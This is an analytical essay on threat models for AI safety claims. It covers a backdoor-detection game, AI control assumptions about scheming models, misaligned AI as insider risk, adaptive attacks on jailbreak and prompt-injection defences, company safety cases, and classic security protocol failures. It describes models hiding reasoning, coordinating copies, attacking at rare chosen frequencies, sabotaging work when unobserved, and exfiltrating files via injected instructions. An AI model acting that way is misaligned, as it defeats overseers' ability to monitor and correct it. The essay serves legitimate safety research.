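The defender only has to catch the backdoor when the trigger arrives. Christiano and colleagues defined the task this way because Shafi Goldwasser and others had shown in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor that nobody can find by inspecting the model alone. The easier task is still realistic, since developers can monitor a model while it runs.

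### Why the trigger has to be random

The order of the first three moves matters. For example, the functions could be combination locks with about a million possible codes, where exactly one code opens each lock. The attacker picks an original lock that opens with code A, and the referee then draws code T as the trigger. The replacement lock has to behave differently from the original on T, and the original almost certainly doesn't open with T, so the replacement almost certainly does. The defender can therefore try the code it receives and call the lock backdoored if it opens. This strategy fails in about one game in a million.

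If the attacker sees T before it chooses the original, it can pick an original lock that opens with T and a replacement that opens with some other code chosen at random. The defender gets either the original and a random code, or the replacement and T. In both cases, the code is unrelated to the lock and almost certainly doesn't open it, so the defender can only guess which pair it has.

A defender who was right nearly every time is now right half the time, although the locks are the same and the attacker changed only two codes in a million. The attacker has in effect removed an existing backdoor instead of adding one, and the defender can't tell which of the two locks came first. The attacker's task would be even easier if it could choose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues therefore say that the game is interesting because the trigger is drawn at random, after the attacker chooses f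 and before it chooses f*.

### How flexible the functions are

When the trigger is random, the defender's chances depend mostly on how flexible the class of functions is. This flexibility is usually measured by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if it contains a function for every possible pattern of 0s and 1s on those inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

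The class of locks has a VC dimension of 1. For any single code, some lock opens with it and some lock doesn't, but no lock opens with two different codes, so the locks can't produce every pattern on a pair of codes. A class containing every possible function on a million inputs has a VC dimension of a million.

Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability

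max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

and no more, where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender does well if the attacker can change far fewer than one input in every VC, and otherwise may do no better than guessing.

The attack that sets this limit is simple. Suppose the class shatters some set of 100 inputs. The attacker chooses a distribution in which only those inputs ever occur, gives f a random answer on each of them, and then flips the answer on the trigger. It has changed 1 percent of the inputs, but a random pattern with one answer flipped is still a random pattern, so the defender has nothing to go on. (The real proof takes slightly more care.)

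The defender tests the function it received on random inputs, uses the outputs to predict what the original function would have output on the suspicious input, and compares that prediction with the actual output. The random inputs might include some where the attacker changed the function's output, so the defender limits each sample to about 1/(5ε) inputs. It repeats the procedure with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

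If the VC dimension is 100 and the attacker may change one input in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees that the defender wins roughly 99.85 percent of the time. If the attacker may change one input in 1,000, each sample has only 200 inputs, and the proof no longer gives any guarantee.

The VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class. When computing time is unlimited, defending against backdoors is therefore about as hard as learning.

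### Circuits that nobody can check in time

The voting defence can take exponential time, which makes it impractical for a real defender. If a fast program can learn the functions in a class, a fast program can also defend them, but many classes are too rich to learn quickly. Christiano and colleagues consider the class of Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, with size at most polynomial in n. These circuits can compute anything that a reasonably fast program can.

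For this class they proved that no fast detection method does noticeably better than chance, even when the backdoored circuit differs from the original on a single input out of 2^n. Their proof makes two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that an efficient method can rewrite circuits so that, if two circuits behave identically, no fast program can tell their rewritten versions apart.

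The attacker in the proof starts with a circuit whose answers look random, so a flipped answer on the trigger doesn't look out of place. Rewriting the circuit hides the part that treats the trigger as a special case. As with the theorem about CBC, any fast method that beat this attacker would break one of the proof's assumptions.

A defender with unlimited time would almost always win against the same attacker, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially and its product with 2^−n is negligible. The circuit and its input contain enough information to reveal the backdoor, but a defender with limited time can't extract it.

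Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like the one in the proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obscure in some looser sense, and researchers already work hard to reverse engineer ordinary networks.

Their other example, a decision tree, is more encouraging. The tree checks one bit of the input at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 30 branches down receives about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, all the leaves at that depth or below together receive at most about one in a million. A backdoor that changes very few answers will usually involve a very deep leaf, so the defender only has to run the input through the tree once and see how deep it goes, without learning anything about the original function.

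### What the random trigger excludes

In the analogy with deceptive alignment, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one and the trigger is an input on which f* stops cooperating. The game draws the trigger at random, but in a real model it would depend on the model's design and training data, and a deceptive model would stop cooperating precisely on inputs that don't look like training. Christiano and colleagues call this the flaw in their analogy. For example, the random-trigger rule excludes a model that misbehaves only when it reads about events later than its training data, even though the game is supposed to represent that kind of failure.

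This makes the voting defence much less reassuring. The defence works because relearning the function from a small sample will probably miss a backdoor in a random place. If ordinary training caused the deception, relearning the function might well bring it back. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that examine how the function arrived at its answer, as the one for decision trees does, though they have few examples. Such a defence might detect the part of a model that infers that the model is in training.

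The game is also unfair to the defender, who sees only the finished function, whereas AI developers have the training data and can watch the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the original circuit could easily spot the trigger. The paper calls for versions of the game that give the defender this kind of help.

Theorems about the game therefore don't carry over to misaligned models, whether they show that defence is possible or impossible. A successful defence may depend on the random trigger, and an impossibility proof may depend on the missing training records. But the game does provide two specific rules to change, which Christiano and Shah didn't have when they argued about M, A, C and H.

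It also has an attacker that makes its choices and then leaves. A misaligned model working as an agent would be present the whole time and could make new choices after every task.

### What AI control assumes about the model

AI control deals with that attacker directly. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* asks AI companies to adopt safety measures that prevent unacceptable outcomes "even if the AIs are misaligned and intentionally try to subvert" them. Shlegeris runs Redwood, a research organisation, and he lists what he and his colleagues have usually assumed about such a model in Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*:

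- It consistently tries to defeat the safety measures.
- It is very good at working out a strategy for this, and can do so without writing down any reasoning that people could read.
- All its copies can follow one coordinated strategy.
- It knows exactly which safety measures the developers use, and knows a lot about the tasks it will receive.
- Its copies are perfect at finding Schelling points, the choices that separate parties converge on without communicating, as two people who lose each other at a station might both go to the clock.
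- It can attack at random with whatever frequency it chooses, for example once in 10,000 tasks.

In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind similarly assume that all copies of an untrusted model cooperate towards one goal, and that staff and weaker models can be trusted. They don't expect real models to be that adversarial.

Shlegeris deliberately left the attacker's skill at carrying out its strategy off the list. He assumes that the strategy is perfect, but researchers measure how well the attacker can carry it out. The Dolev–Yao model, by comparison, assumes both what the attacker can do (control the entire network) and what it can't (break the encryption). In the experiments for the original AI control paper, Shlegeris's team built a system that wrote code containing hidden flaws, and some of the flaws got past every safety measure. The team counted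 how often the flaws got through and used the figure as a conservative estimate of the risk.

AI control sets a different standard from Christiano's loop, where one coherent failure story is enough to send the researcher back to work. In AI control, the critic has to show both that an action would cause a catastrophe and that the model would find that action often enough to matter. Shlegeris argues that planners have to stop being conservative somewhere, "or else there's no planning to do".

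The standard makes sense only for models of limited ability. A superintelligence of the sort Yudkowsky writes about would presumably find the catastrophic action every time. Shlegeris expects such systems eventually, but he thinks that very dangerous, extremely useful AIs that can still be controlled will come first. Many people worried about AI would prefer a stricter rule, under which nobody builds or deploys a very capable model that might be dangerously misaligned. Shlegeris doesn't dispute that their rule is safer, but he prefers control because he thinks it is much more likely to be adopted in the political situation he expects.

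### Why assume so much competence?

Shlegeris considers each of the assumptions plausible for models that AI control could still handle. A model may know a lot about the company that runs it, because its training data include news reports and published papers about the company's safety measures. The company may also train it on internal information to make it better at its job. The model might guess the remaining measures or notice them in use.

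He doesn't think the strategy is very hard to work out either. He estimates that a person with an IQ of 140 who knows mathematics and game theory could often find a nearly optimal one in under an hour, at least against the methods he expects developers to use. He is much less sure about Schelling points, which he says could go either way. He also worries that training a model not to scheme will mostly remove the incompetent schemers, which would make the assumptions more accurate for the schemers that remain.

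His other main reason concerns testing. I find it the more persuasive of the two because it doesn't follow from any general argument for worst-case thinking.

It is very hard to show that a model lacks one of these abilities. A scheming model might hide what it can do, so evaluators have to train it to do its best at the task. But training can also teach the model something it couldn't do before.

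Evaluators can't find out whether a model is already able to attack at a chosen frequency by training it to do so. A neural network can easily represent the behaviour "do this 0.01 percent of the time", so the trained model will probably succeed whether or not it could have done so before training. Measuring how well a model carries out a particular plan is closer to an ordinary test of skill. Shlegeris therefore assumes the worst about abilities that evaluators can't measure, such as attacking at a chosen frequency, and has them measure the rest.

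Assuming that a model can coordinate with its copies also makes it harder for developers to justify a weak safety case. If they could argue that their model coordinates badly, some might deliberately mislead people, and others might run several weak experiments and rely on the ones that happened to come out well.

Shlegeris compares the approach to Kerckhoffs's principle and repeats a story from the computer scientist Steven Bellovin. A former US National Security Agency official told Bellovin that people there normally assumed serial number 1 of any new device went straight to the Kremlin. Shlegeris admits the comparison is imperfect, because AI developers may have much more control over what their models find out than the United States had over what reached Moscow.

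### Why Shlegeris became less keen

In the same Redwood Research essay, Shlegeris says about half of the research on AI control should make these assumptions. He is less enthusiastic about them than he was a year earlier, though he hasn't decided that they are false. They are most useful to a developer who has to prove to somebody else that a model is safe, and he no longer thinks AI companies are very likely to do this.

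He had hoped that regulators could name a test that was strict, clear and hard to cheat. He has since become more pessimistic about strong regulation and says all the AI companies consider this degree of caution too expensive. If AI surpasses human abilities within five years of his essay, he thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that no leading company will follow a plan that clear evidence shows would keep the risk of catastrophe below 1 percent a year.

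The nuclear industry had to defend its plants against the attacker the NRC commissioners adopted, even if it objected to the assumptions. No regulator requires anyone to defend an AI system against Shlegeris's attacker, so his assumptions mainly help researchers choose which safety measures to work on. They can mislead researchers in that choice, because a measure that works only against a less capable model will look worthless. For example, having one copy of a model check another's work takes few resources and may be very effective, provided that the copies don't conspire. Shlegeris would do most of his work under the conservative assumptions and then give measures like this some extra credit. He describes this adjustment as ad hoc, and it brings back some of the personal judgment that the assumptions were supposed to remove.

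He also doubts that most of the danger comes from models that fit the whole description. The first misaligned models able to cause a catastrophe may be too incompetent or inconsistent to fit it, and he wants other researchers to study these models under weaker assumptions.

Some of the assumptions lead to odd results. In one study, the researchers needed a complicated program running on graphics processors to calculate how often an AI should attack to do as well as possible. Shlegeris calls it "basically absurd" to think that the AI could do this in its head. He kept the assumption that the AI picks the best strategy available because he knew of no alternative as principled.

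Deciding which models to trust is even messier. AI control usually relies on some trusted components, such as a weaker model that helps monitor the stronger one. Shlegeris suspects that the idea of a trusted model isn't robust enough to rely on when control becomes important. If a supposedly trusted model is working for the attacker, the other assumptions are no longer conservative, however cunning the untrusted model is assumed to be.

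### Insiders who may mean no harm

A misaligned model inside a company resembles a disloyal employee. Shlegeris (2025) makes this comparison to a security audience in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, and Google DeepMind (2026) likens untrusted agents to a rogue employee who already has access to the office. But insider-threat professionals define the problem more broadly than AI control researchers do.

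*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) applies the US government's definition of insider risk to AI. That definition is the threat that someone with authorised access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. Anyone who has such access and does something that can cause damage meets it, whether or not they intend harm or believe the action is right. The definition covers both leaks, as when an official deliberately gives classified documents to a newspaper, and spills, as when an official discloses them by accident.

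Pistillo and colleagues wrote their memorandum for the US government, which has been giving AI models a great deal of access. Models now run on some of the military's classified networks, and the military's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. Yet most of the official definitions refer to "a person" or define an insider as "personnel". Read literally, they exclude an AI model with the same access as a human analyst. This gap exists because the people who wrote the definitions had humans in mind, and it doesn't depend on how likely or harmful the model's actions are.

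The memorandum distinguishes a model's mistakes from misalignment but counts both as insider risk. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* also includes models that hostile states or criminals have subverted. A security officer can therefore respond to an incident before anyone knows whether the model intended it, which helps when nobody is sure how to find out.

Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* points out that AI models could have both the access of insiders and the numbers of outsiders. An ordinary human insider has broad access but is surrounded by loyal colleagues, while outside attackers outnumber the defenders but start without access. Pistillo and colleagues are more careful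 about the evidence, and acknowledge that misbehaviour in controlled experiments doesn't show that models will do the same in real use.

Three simple cases show how much depends on the choice of rules:

| What happens | Game with switches | Backdoor game | AI control | Insider risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider hides instructions in an email, and the model follows them and sends out private files | Counts if `inject_infer` is on | Doesn't count, because nobody changed the model | Outside the usual assumptions, because the attacker is an outsider | Counts |
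| A misaligned model sabotages its work when it sees no sign of a test | Doesn't count as an attack | Counts only if a random trigger is a fair substitute for the missing signs | Counts | Counts |
| A model with no hidden goals sends a secret file to the wrong person | Doesn't count as an attack | Doesn't count | Doesn't count as an attack | Counts |

The last column assumes that the model had authorised access to the files and that their disclosure could harm national security. A model that broke into another organisation's computers wouldn't obviously be an insider there.

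Within those limits, the definition covers almost any failure story because it doesn't specify what the insider can do, what it knows or what resources it has. An agency can use the definition to decide which events to worry about, but a developer can't prove that a system is secure against an insider with no stated limits. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that agencies test models adversarially in the settings where they will be used. Whoever runs those tests will have to decide how capable an insider to assume.

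## Testing a safety claim within the stated rules

Testers can make almost any system look secure by giving the attacker too few advantages. Machine-learning researchers learned this with image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. An adversarial example is an input designed to make such a program go wrong, often a picture changed so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Researchers kept publishing defences against these inputs, and others quickly broke most of them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, put much of the blame on poor testing.

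"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" asks every designer to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without such a statement, a proposed defence is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". If a designer claims only that a classifier is "robust", a critic can refute this by altering the entire image or changing the classifier's parameters. But if the designer can dismiss each attack as unfair after seeing it, nobody can refute the claim.

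A testable version might be that the classifier still recognises a picture after an attacker has changed the brightness of each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 256, even if the attacker knows exactly how the classifier works. A critic can disprove this by finding a change within that limit that makes the classifier fail. An attack that succeeds by changing one pixel by 50 levels may show that the defence is of little practical use, and Carlini and colleagues consider such results worth publishing, but it doesn't break the defence because it exceeds the limit.

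Researchers who test image classifiers under limits on pixel changes admit that real attackers don't obey those limits. They keep the limits because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too, although passing the test doesn't show that it would withstand one.

The attacker in these tests should also know about the defence. Carlini and a co-author once tested defences against an attacker who didn't, to show that some failed even then. They later regretted not explaining this purpose, and they discourage other researchers from citing their paper to justify such weak tests.

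Even with clear rules, measuring robustness is difficult. To find out how a classifier does on ordinary pictures, testers can try a few hundred and take the average. Its worst-case error rate is

average over pictures x of max over permitted changes x′ of [1 if the classifier gets x′ wrong, otherwise 0]

and testers usually can't compute the maximum. They run an attack instead and count the changes it finds. Suppose some permitted change would fool the classifier on 600 pictures out of 1,000, but the attack finds only 50 of them. The designer reports that the classifier withstood attack on 95 percent of pictures, when the true figure is 40 percent. A weak attack can make a defence look better than it is, but never worse.

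### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

The same problem recurred with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences. Some targeted jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its developer's rules, and others targeted prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

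The original papers had used fixed lists of old attacks, or generic automated attacks with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. They considered three levels of access: the model's full internals, its outputs with their probabilities, and its outputs alone. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The human attackers succeeded in every scenario in the comparison, while the fixed list succeeded in none.

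Two of the defences try to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request. Attacks from a standard, fixed set succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time. Attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both, and the contestants found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

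Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that their attacks weren't just exploiting faults in the scoring. They tested each defence separately, so the results don't show how well several would work together. They also didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break, which Common Criteria evaluations do measure. They would accept a defence that no existing technology could overcome, but not one that a cluster of graphics processors could beat in a day. A company that only wants to discourage casual misuse might reasonably settle for a weaker defence, provided it doesn't claim to do more than that.

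### Who plays the attacker, and with what?

A red team's affordances are what the test rules let it see, choose and change. The test organiser has at least five decisions to make, each of which can help or hinder the attacker.

| Decision | Rules that hinder the attacker | Rules that help the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | Staff with a list of known attacks | Specialists, or the strongest available AI models |
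| What they know | What an ordinary customer can see | The whole design, including the monitoring |
| What they may change | The wording of one request | The model's instructions, training and plan of attack |
| How long they get | One afternoon | Months, with results after each attempt |
| What counts as a win | A harmful act that succeeds | Any forbidden step, even if a safeguard then stops it |

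OpenAI has its strongest models attack the systems in which it trains new ones. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents that they are supposed to be isolated from. These are good winning conditions because engineers can check whether a message reached the internet, much as a guess can be checked against the secret bit in an encryption game. The choice of attacker is more problematic, because a misaligned model that wanted to hide its abilities would have a reason to lose.

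In AI control, the red team usually plays the misaligned model. Under the conservative assumptions Shlegeris lists, it knows the safety measures and can use the best strategy it finds against them. These rules favour the red team so that the test will overstate the danger from the real model. Suppose the red team gets a harmful action past the safeguards in 2 percent of its attempts. If the real model knows less and plans no better, its success rate should be no higher than that. If the organisers had hidden the monitoring system from the red team, they would also have to show that the real model couldn't find out about it, which is much harder.

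The 2 percent is an overestimate only if the red team can carry out an attack at least as well as the model. Extra information can make up for some lack of skill, but nobody knows how much. A team of people therefore can't show what a more capable model would find.

Running more tests doesn't remove this limit. If a red team tries one attack 300 times and it fails every time, the team can be 95 percent confident that the attack works less than about 1 percent of the time. But this applies only to that attack under those conditions, and another attack might work every time. The 12 defences are an example, since most of their designers had seen attacks fail almost every time.

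Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the designer has to show that no attack works. A red team's failure to find an attack is weak evidence of robustness because, unlike a cryptographic reduction, it doesn't cover attacks that nobody has tried.

### What security red teams do differently

Security engineers have organised red teams for much longer than AI companies have. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of the older practice. They draw on a review of 69 papers about security red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none of them described the preparatory stage in which a security red team and its host agree on the terms of the exercise.

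The rules of engagement for a red-team test set out its scope, the threat model, what the red team must not touch, and the team's legal protection. The host promises not to prosecute testers who act in good faith, and agrees with them on when they may publish. The testers promise to stay within the limits and report what they find. Sinha and colleagues complain that many AI companies' usage policies give outside researchers no such legal protection.

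Sinha and colleagues also criticise AI red teams for attacking only the model. An AI agent is a model surrounded by ordinary software, and an intruder will use whichever part is weakest. Some people object that AI differs so much from other software that security methods will impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers don't care whether a flaw is an AI problem or a software problem. This seems right, and it would also apply to a misaligned model.

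Software and AI models differ more in how they can be repaired than in how they are attacked. Programmers can often fix a software flaw with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, for example, for over a decade with little progress. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend designs that stay secure even when the model inside them is not, which is also the aim of AI control.

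Their advice on choosing the attacker is harder to reconcile with AI control. They want red teams to imitate real attackers, using intelligence about what particular groups have done, and they object to speculation without that basis. This makes sense for criminals and hostile states, which leave a record. In 2025 they could write that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk, or showed misalignment only in artificial scenarios. The incidents of 2026 have made that judgment out of date, but even a full record of what today's models have done wouldn't show how a more capable model would attack. Generous assumptions are probably the best substitute for intelligence about that attacker.

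### How the assumptions reach the public

Companies often use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before anyone outside can test them. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from this internal use. But the laws set no minimum standard for a company's plan, so each company largely chooses its own assumptions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) proposes a common format for the reports.

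The format covers two kinds of attacker, a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses one. For each, the company reports on means, motive and opportunity. A model's means include its skill at programming and at concealing its reasoning. Evidence about its motive comes partly from "honeypot" tests, which offer the model a tempting chance to misbehave. Its opportunity depends on what it has permission to do and how closely anyone watches it. The format excludes honest mistakes, though the government's definition of insider risk would include them.

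Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so a company can argue that any one of them is missing. Security engineers normally assume the attacker has a motive, as AI control researchers do, and argue that the means or opportunity is missing. A company that argues its model lacks a motive relies on tests that a scheming model would try to pass.

The AI company Anthropic has relied partly on the second kind of argument. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6 states a threat model and then defends a series of numbered claims, including that the model has no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and that it couldn't undermine the tests of its alignment, partly because it is unreliable at complex tasks. The numbering helps critics dispute one claim without disputing the whole report. But the claim about unreliability is nearly the opposite of a conservative assumption, and it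 will get weaker as models improve.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presents its evidence clearly, though more analysis would improve it in places. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and development was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. That gave readers less reason to believe the rating, though it didn't show that the risk was high.

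According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its next risk report. It kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. Once models score near the top of a test, the test can no longer support a claim that they lack the ability it measures.

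OpenAI wants to go further and write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities keep emerging and make it hard to match the rigor of the aviation or nuclear industries.

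Under the guidelines, developers should attack their own containment with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, so a developer could satisfy them and still know little about the risks of releasing the model.

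The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted any attempt at misaligned behaviour to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. He is disputing the winning condition, and he has a good point, because a company that counts only successful attacks won't learn about the model's intentions until its safeguards have failed.

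By November 2026, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before public release.

### A checklist for reading a safety case

A reader who can't run any tests can still take a safety case one assumption at a time and ask three questions.

1. Has the company stated the assumption? It should say what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and which people, programs or models it trusts. If no possible result would count against a sentence such as "our safeguards are robust", the sentence isn't yet a claim.
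2. Has anyone tested it? The attacker in the test should have known about the defence and adapted to it. Someone also has to check that the safeguard is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted eleven months. ai.rud.is adds that Anthropic hadn't noticed it earlier, and that the company retroactively gave itself a worse rating on known chemical and biological weapons. However well a filter does in tests, it can't block anything while it is switched off.
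3. Has anyone outside the company checked? It matters how much they saw and what they may publish. For Anthropic (2025), a pilot risk report, METR saw all the text that the company removed from the public version, and commented on whether removing it was appropriate.

OpenAI's arrangements show why the third question needs a detailed answer. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR among them. Another assessor, Apollo Research, is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine four claims:

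- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming don't bring out subversion.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- If they did, the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Much depends on the last claim, because if subversion is undetectable, the fact that nobody has seen any is hardly reassuring.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. He approves of the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

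The public can check even less. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, points out that no outsider can confirm that the inspectors tested the same system that people are using, or that the test transcript is complete. Makers of operating systems can already offer better evidence through reproducible builds, which let an outsider compile the published code and compare the result's digest with that of the software the company distributes.

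## Security failures that the stated model had left out

A safety case can pass all three of these checks and still fail, because testers who keep to the stated rules won't try attacks outside them. This has happened many times in security engineering. In each of the four cases below, somebody did something beyond what the designers had stated or assumed an attacker could do, and engineers then had to work out what to add to the model.

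### A dishonest user

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people on a network confirm each other's identity. They assumed an intruder who could read, alter and replay any message. Each user has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to that user, and a secret key for decrypting it. Apart from the steps for looking up keys, there are three messages:

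1. Alice picks a nonce and sends it to Bob with her name, encrypted with Bob's key.
2. Bob picks his own nonce and sends both nonces back, encrypted with Alice's key.
3. Alice returns Bob's nonce, encrypted with Bob's key.

Only Bob can read the first message, so when her nonce comes back, Alice concludes that he is there. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice from the third message.

*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) showed how an intruder could impersonate Alice without breaking any encryption. The intruder, called Charlie in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022), is an ordinary user of the network. Alice begins by opening a session with him. Charlie decrypts her nonce and name, re-encrypts them with Bob's key and sends them to Bob. Bob thinks Alice is contacting him and replies with both nonces, encrypted with her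 key. Charlie can't read this reply, but he passes it on to Alice, who expects a message of that form from him. She decrypts it and sends Bob's nonce to Charlie, who can now finish the exchange with Bob in her name. If Bob is a bank, Charlie can then request a transfer of £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

Charlie uses only the network powers that Needham and Schroeder gave their intruder. They hadn't considered that Alice might willingly open a session with someone dishonest, and nobody published the attack for 17 years.

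In Lowe's correction, Bob includes his own name in the second message. Alice expects to see Charlie's name there, so she rejects the message if Charlie passes it on. Lowe conjectured that the new version was safe against every attack that doesn't depend on properties of the encryption method. In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, he then used a program to check it for a small system, and proved that if the small system is secure, so is one of any size. In *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later removed the condition about encryption with a proof that doesn't treat the encryption as perfect.

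Cryptographers now usually list this power explicitly. In the games Rogaway describes for such protocols, the attacker can make a "Corrupt" query to obtain everything a chosen participant has stored.

### An attacker with a clock

The encryption games represent a computer as an oracle that takes a question and returns an answer. A real computer also takes time to answer. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), Paul Kocher showed that an attacker who measures this time can work out a secret key.

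The attack works on public-key systems in which the computer raises a number taken from the message to a secret power. A simple program reads the secret exponent one bit at a time and does an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. The time each multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers being multiplied. An attacker who knows the messages and the first few bits can repeat the calculation up to that point and predict how long the next multiplication would take for each message. The attacker guesses that the next bit is 1 and subtracts the predicted times from the measured totals. The remaining times vary less from one message to another if the guess is right, and more if it is wrong.

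If 412 steps remain unexplained and each contributes equally to the variance of the times, a correct prediction leaves 411 steps' worth of variance and a wrong one leaves 413. With enough measurements, the attacker can tell whether the prediction was correct and then move on to the next bit.

Kocher's timing attack doesn't contradict any theorem about RSA, because the definitions didn't include how long the private-key computation takes. His main remedy was to multiply the message by a secret random number first and correct the result afterwards, so that the attacker can't predict how long any step will take. But researchers soon recovered keys from power consumption and radio emissions as well, and designers wanted a model that covered more than time.

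Leakage models give the attacker some information about the inside of the computer. Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin, in *Physically Observable Cryptography* (2004), assumed that only computation leaks information, so a key sitting unused in memory is safe. J. Alex Halderman and colleagues contradicted this assumption in *Lest We Remember* (2008) by showing that memory chips keep their contents for a while after losing power, long enough for a thief to read the keys.

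In 2009 Adi Akavia, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan proposed a model that covers stored keys too. The attacker can choose any efficiently computable function of the key and learn the result, as long as the results don't exceed a fixed total number of bits. If the key has 2,000 bits and the limit is 500, the attacker can ask for the first 500 bits of the key, and the scheme has to stay secure. Without a limit, the attacker could ask for the whole key. A recording of a chip's power consumption can be much longer than the key, and it is hard to tell how many bits of the key it reveals, so designers can't easily check whether a chip stays within the limit.

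### SSH and the packet that arrives in pieces

SSH sends data in packets. The first 32 bits of each packet contain its length, and SSH encrypts them along with the rest to hide where packets begin and end. The receiver therefore has to decrypt the first block to find out how much data to wait for. It can't check the authentication tag, which shows whether anyone has altered the packet, until all of that data has arrived.

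Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002) found that SSH's encryption at the time was insecure. They proposed several small changes and proved that the changed versions were secure even if the attacker could get altered ciphertexts decrypted. One version used CBC with a new random starting block and random padding for every packet.

In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, described an attack on CBC in SSH. The attacker copies an encrypted block from a connection and sends it as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts it and treats the first 32 bits as a length. The attacker then sends random blocks one at a time and counts how many the receiver accepts before it reports a bad tag. This count reveals the length that the receiver read, and the CBC formula converts it into the first 32 bits of the original message block:

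M = M′ ⊕ C ⊕ C′

Here M is the original message block and M′ is what the receiver got by decrypting the copy. C is the ciphertext block that came before the original, and C′ is the one that came before the copy. The attacker has seen both C and C′.

In this simple form the attack would always succeed, but it would take about 2^27 blocks on average, or 2 gigabytes. OpenSSH, the most common version of SSH, made the attack less likely to succeed but quicker by checking the length first. It rejected any length above 2^18 bytes, and then any that didn't give a whole number of blocks. A random 32-bit number passes the first check with probability 2^−14 (1 in 16,384) and both checks with probability 2^−18 (1 in 262,144).

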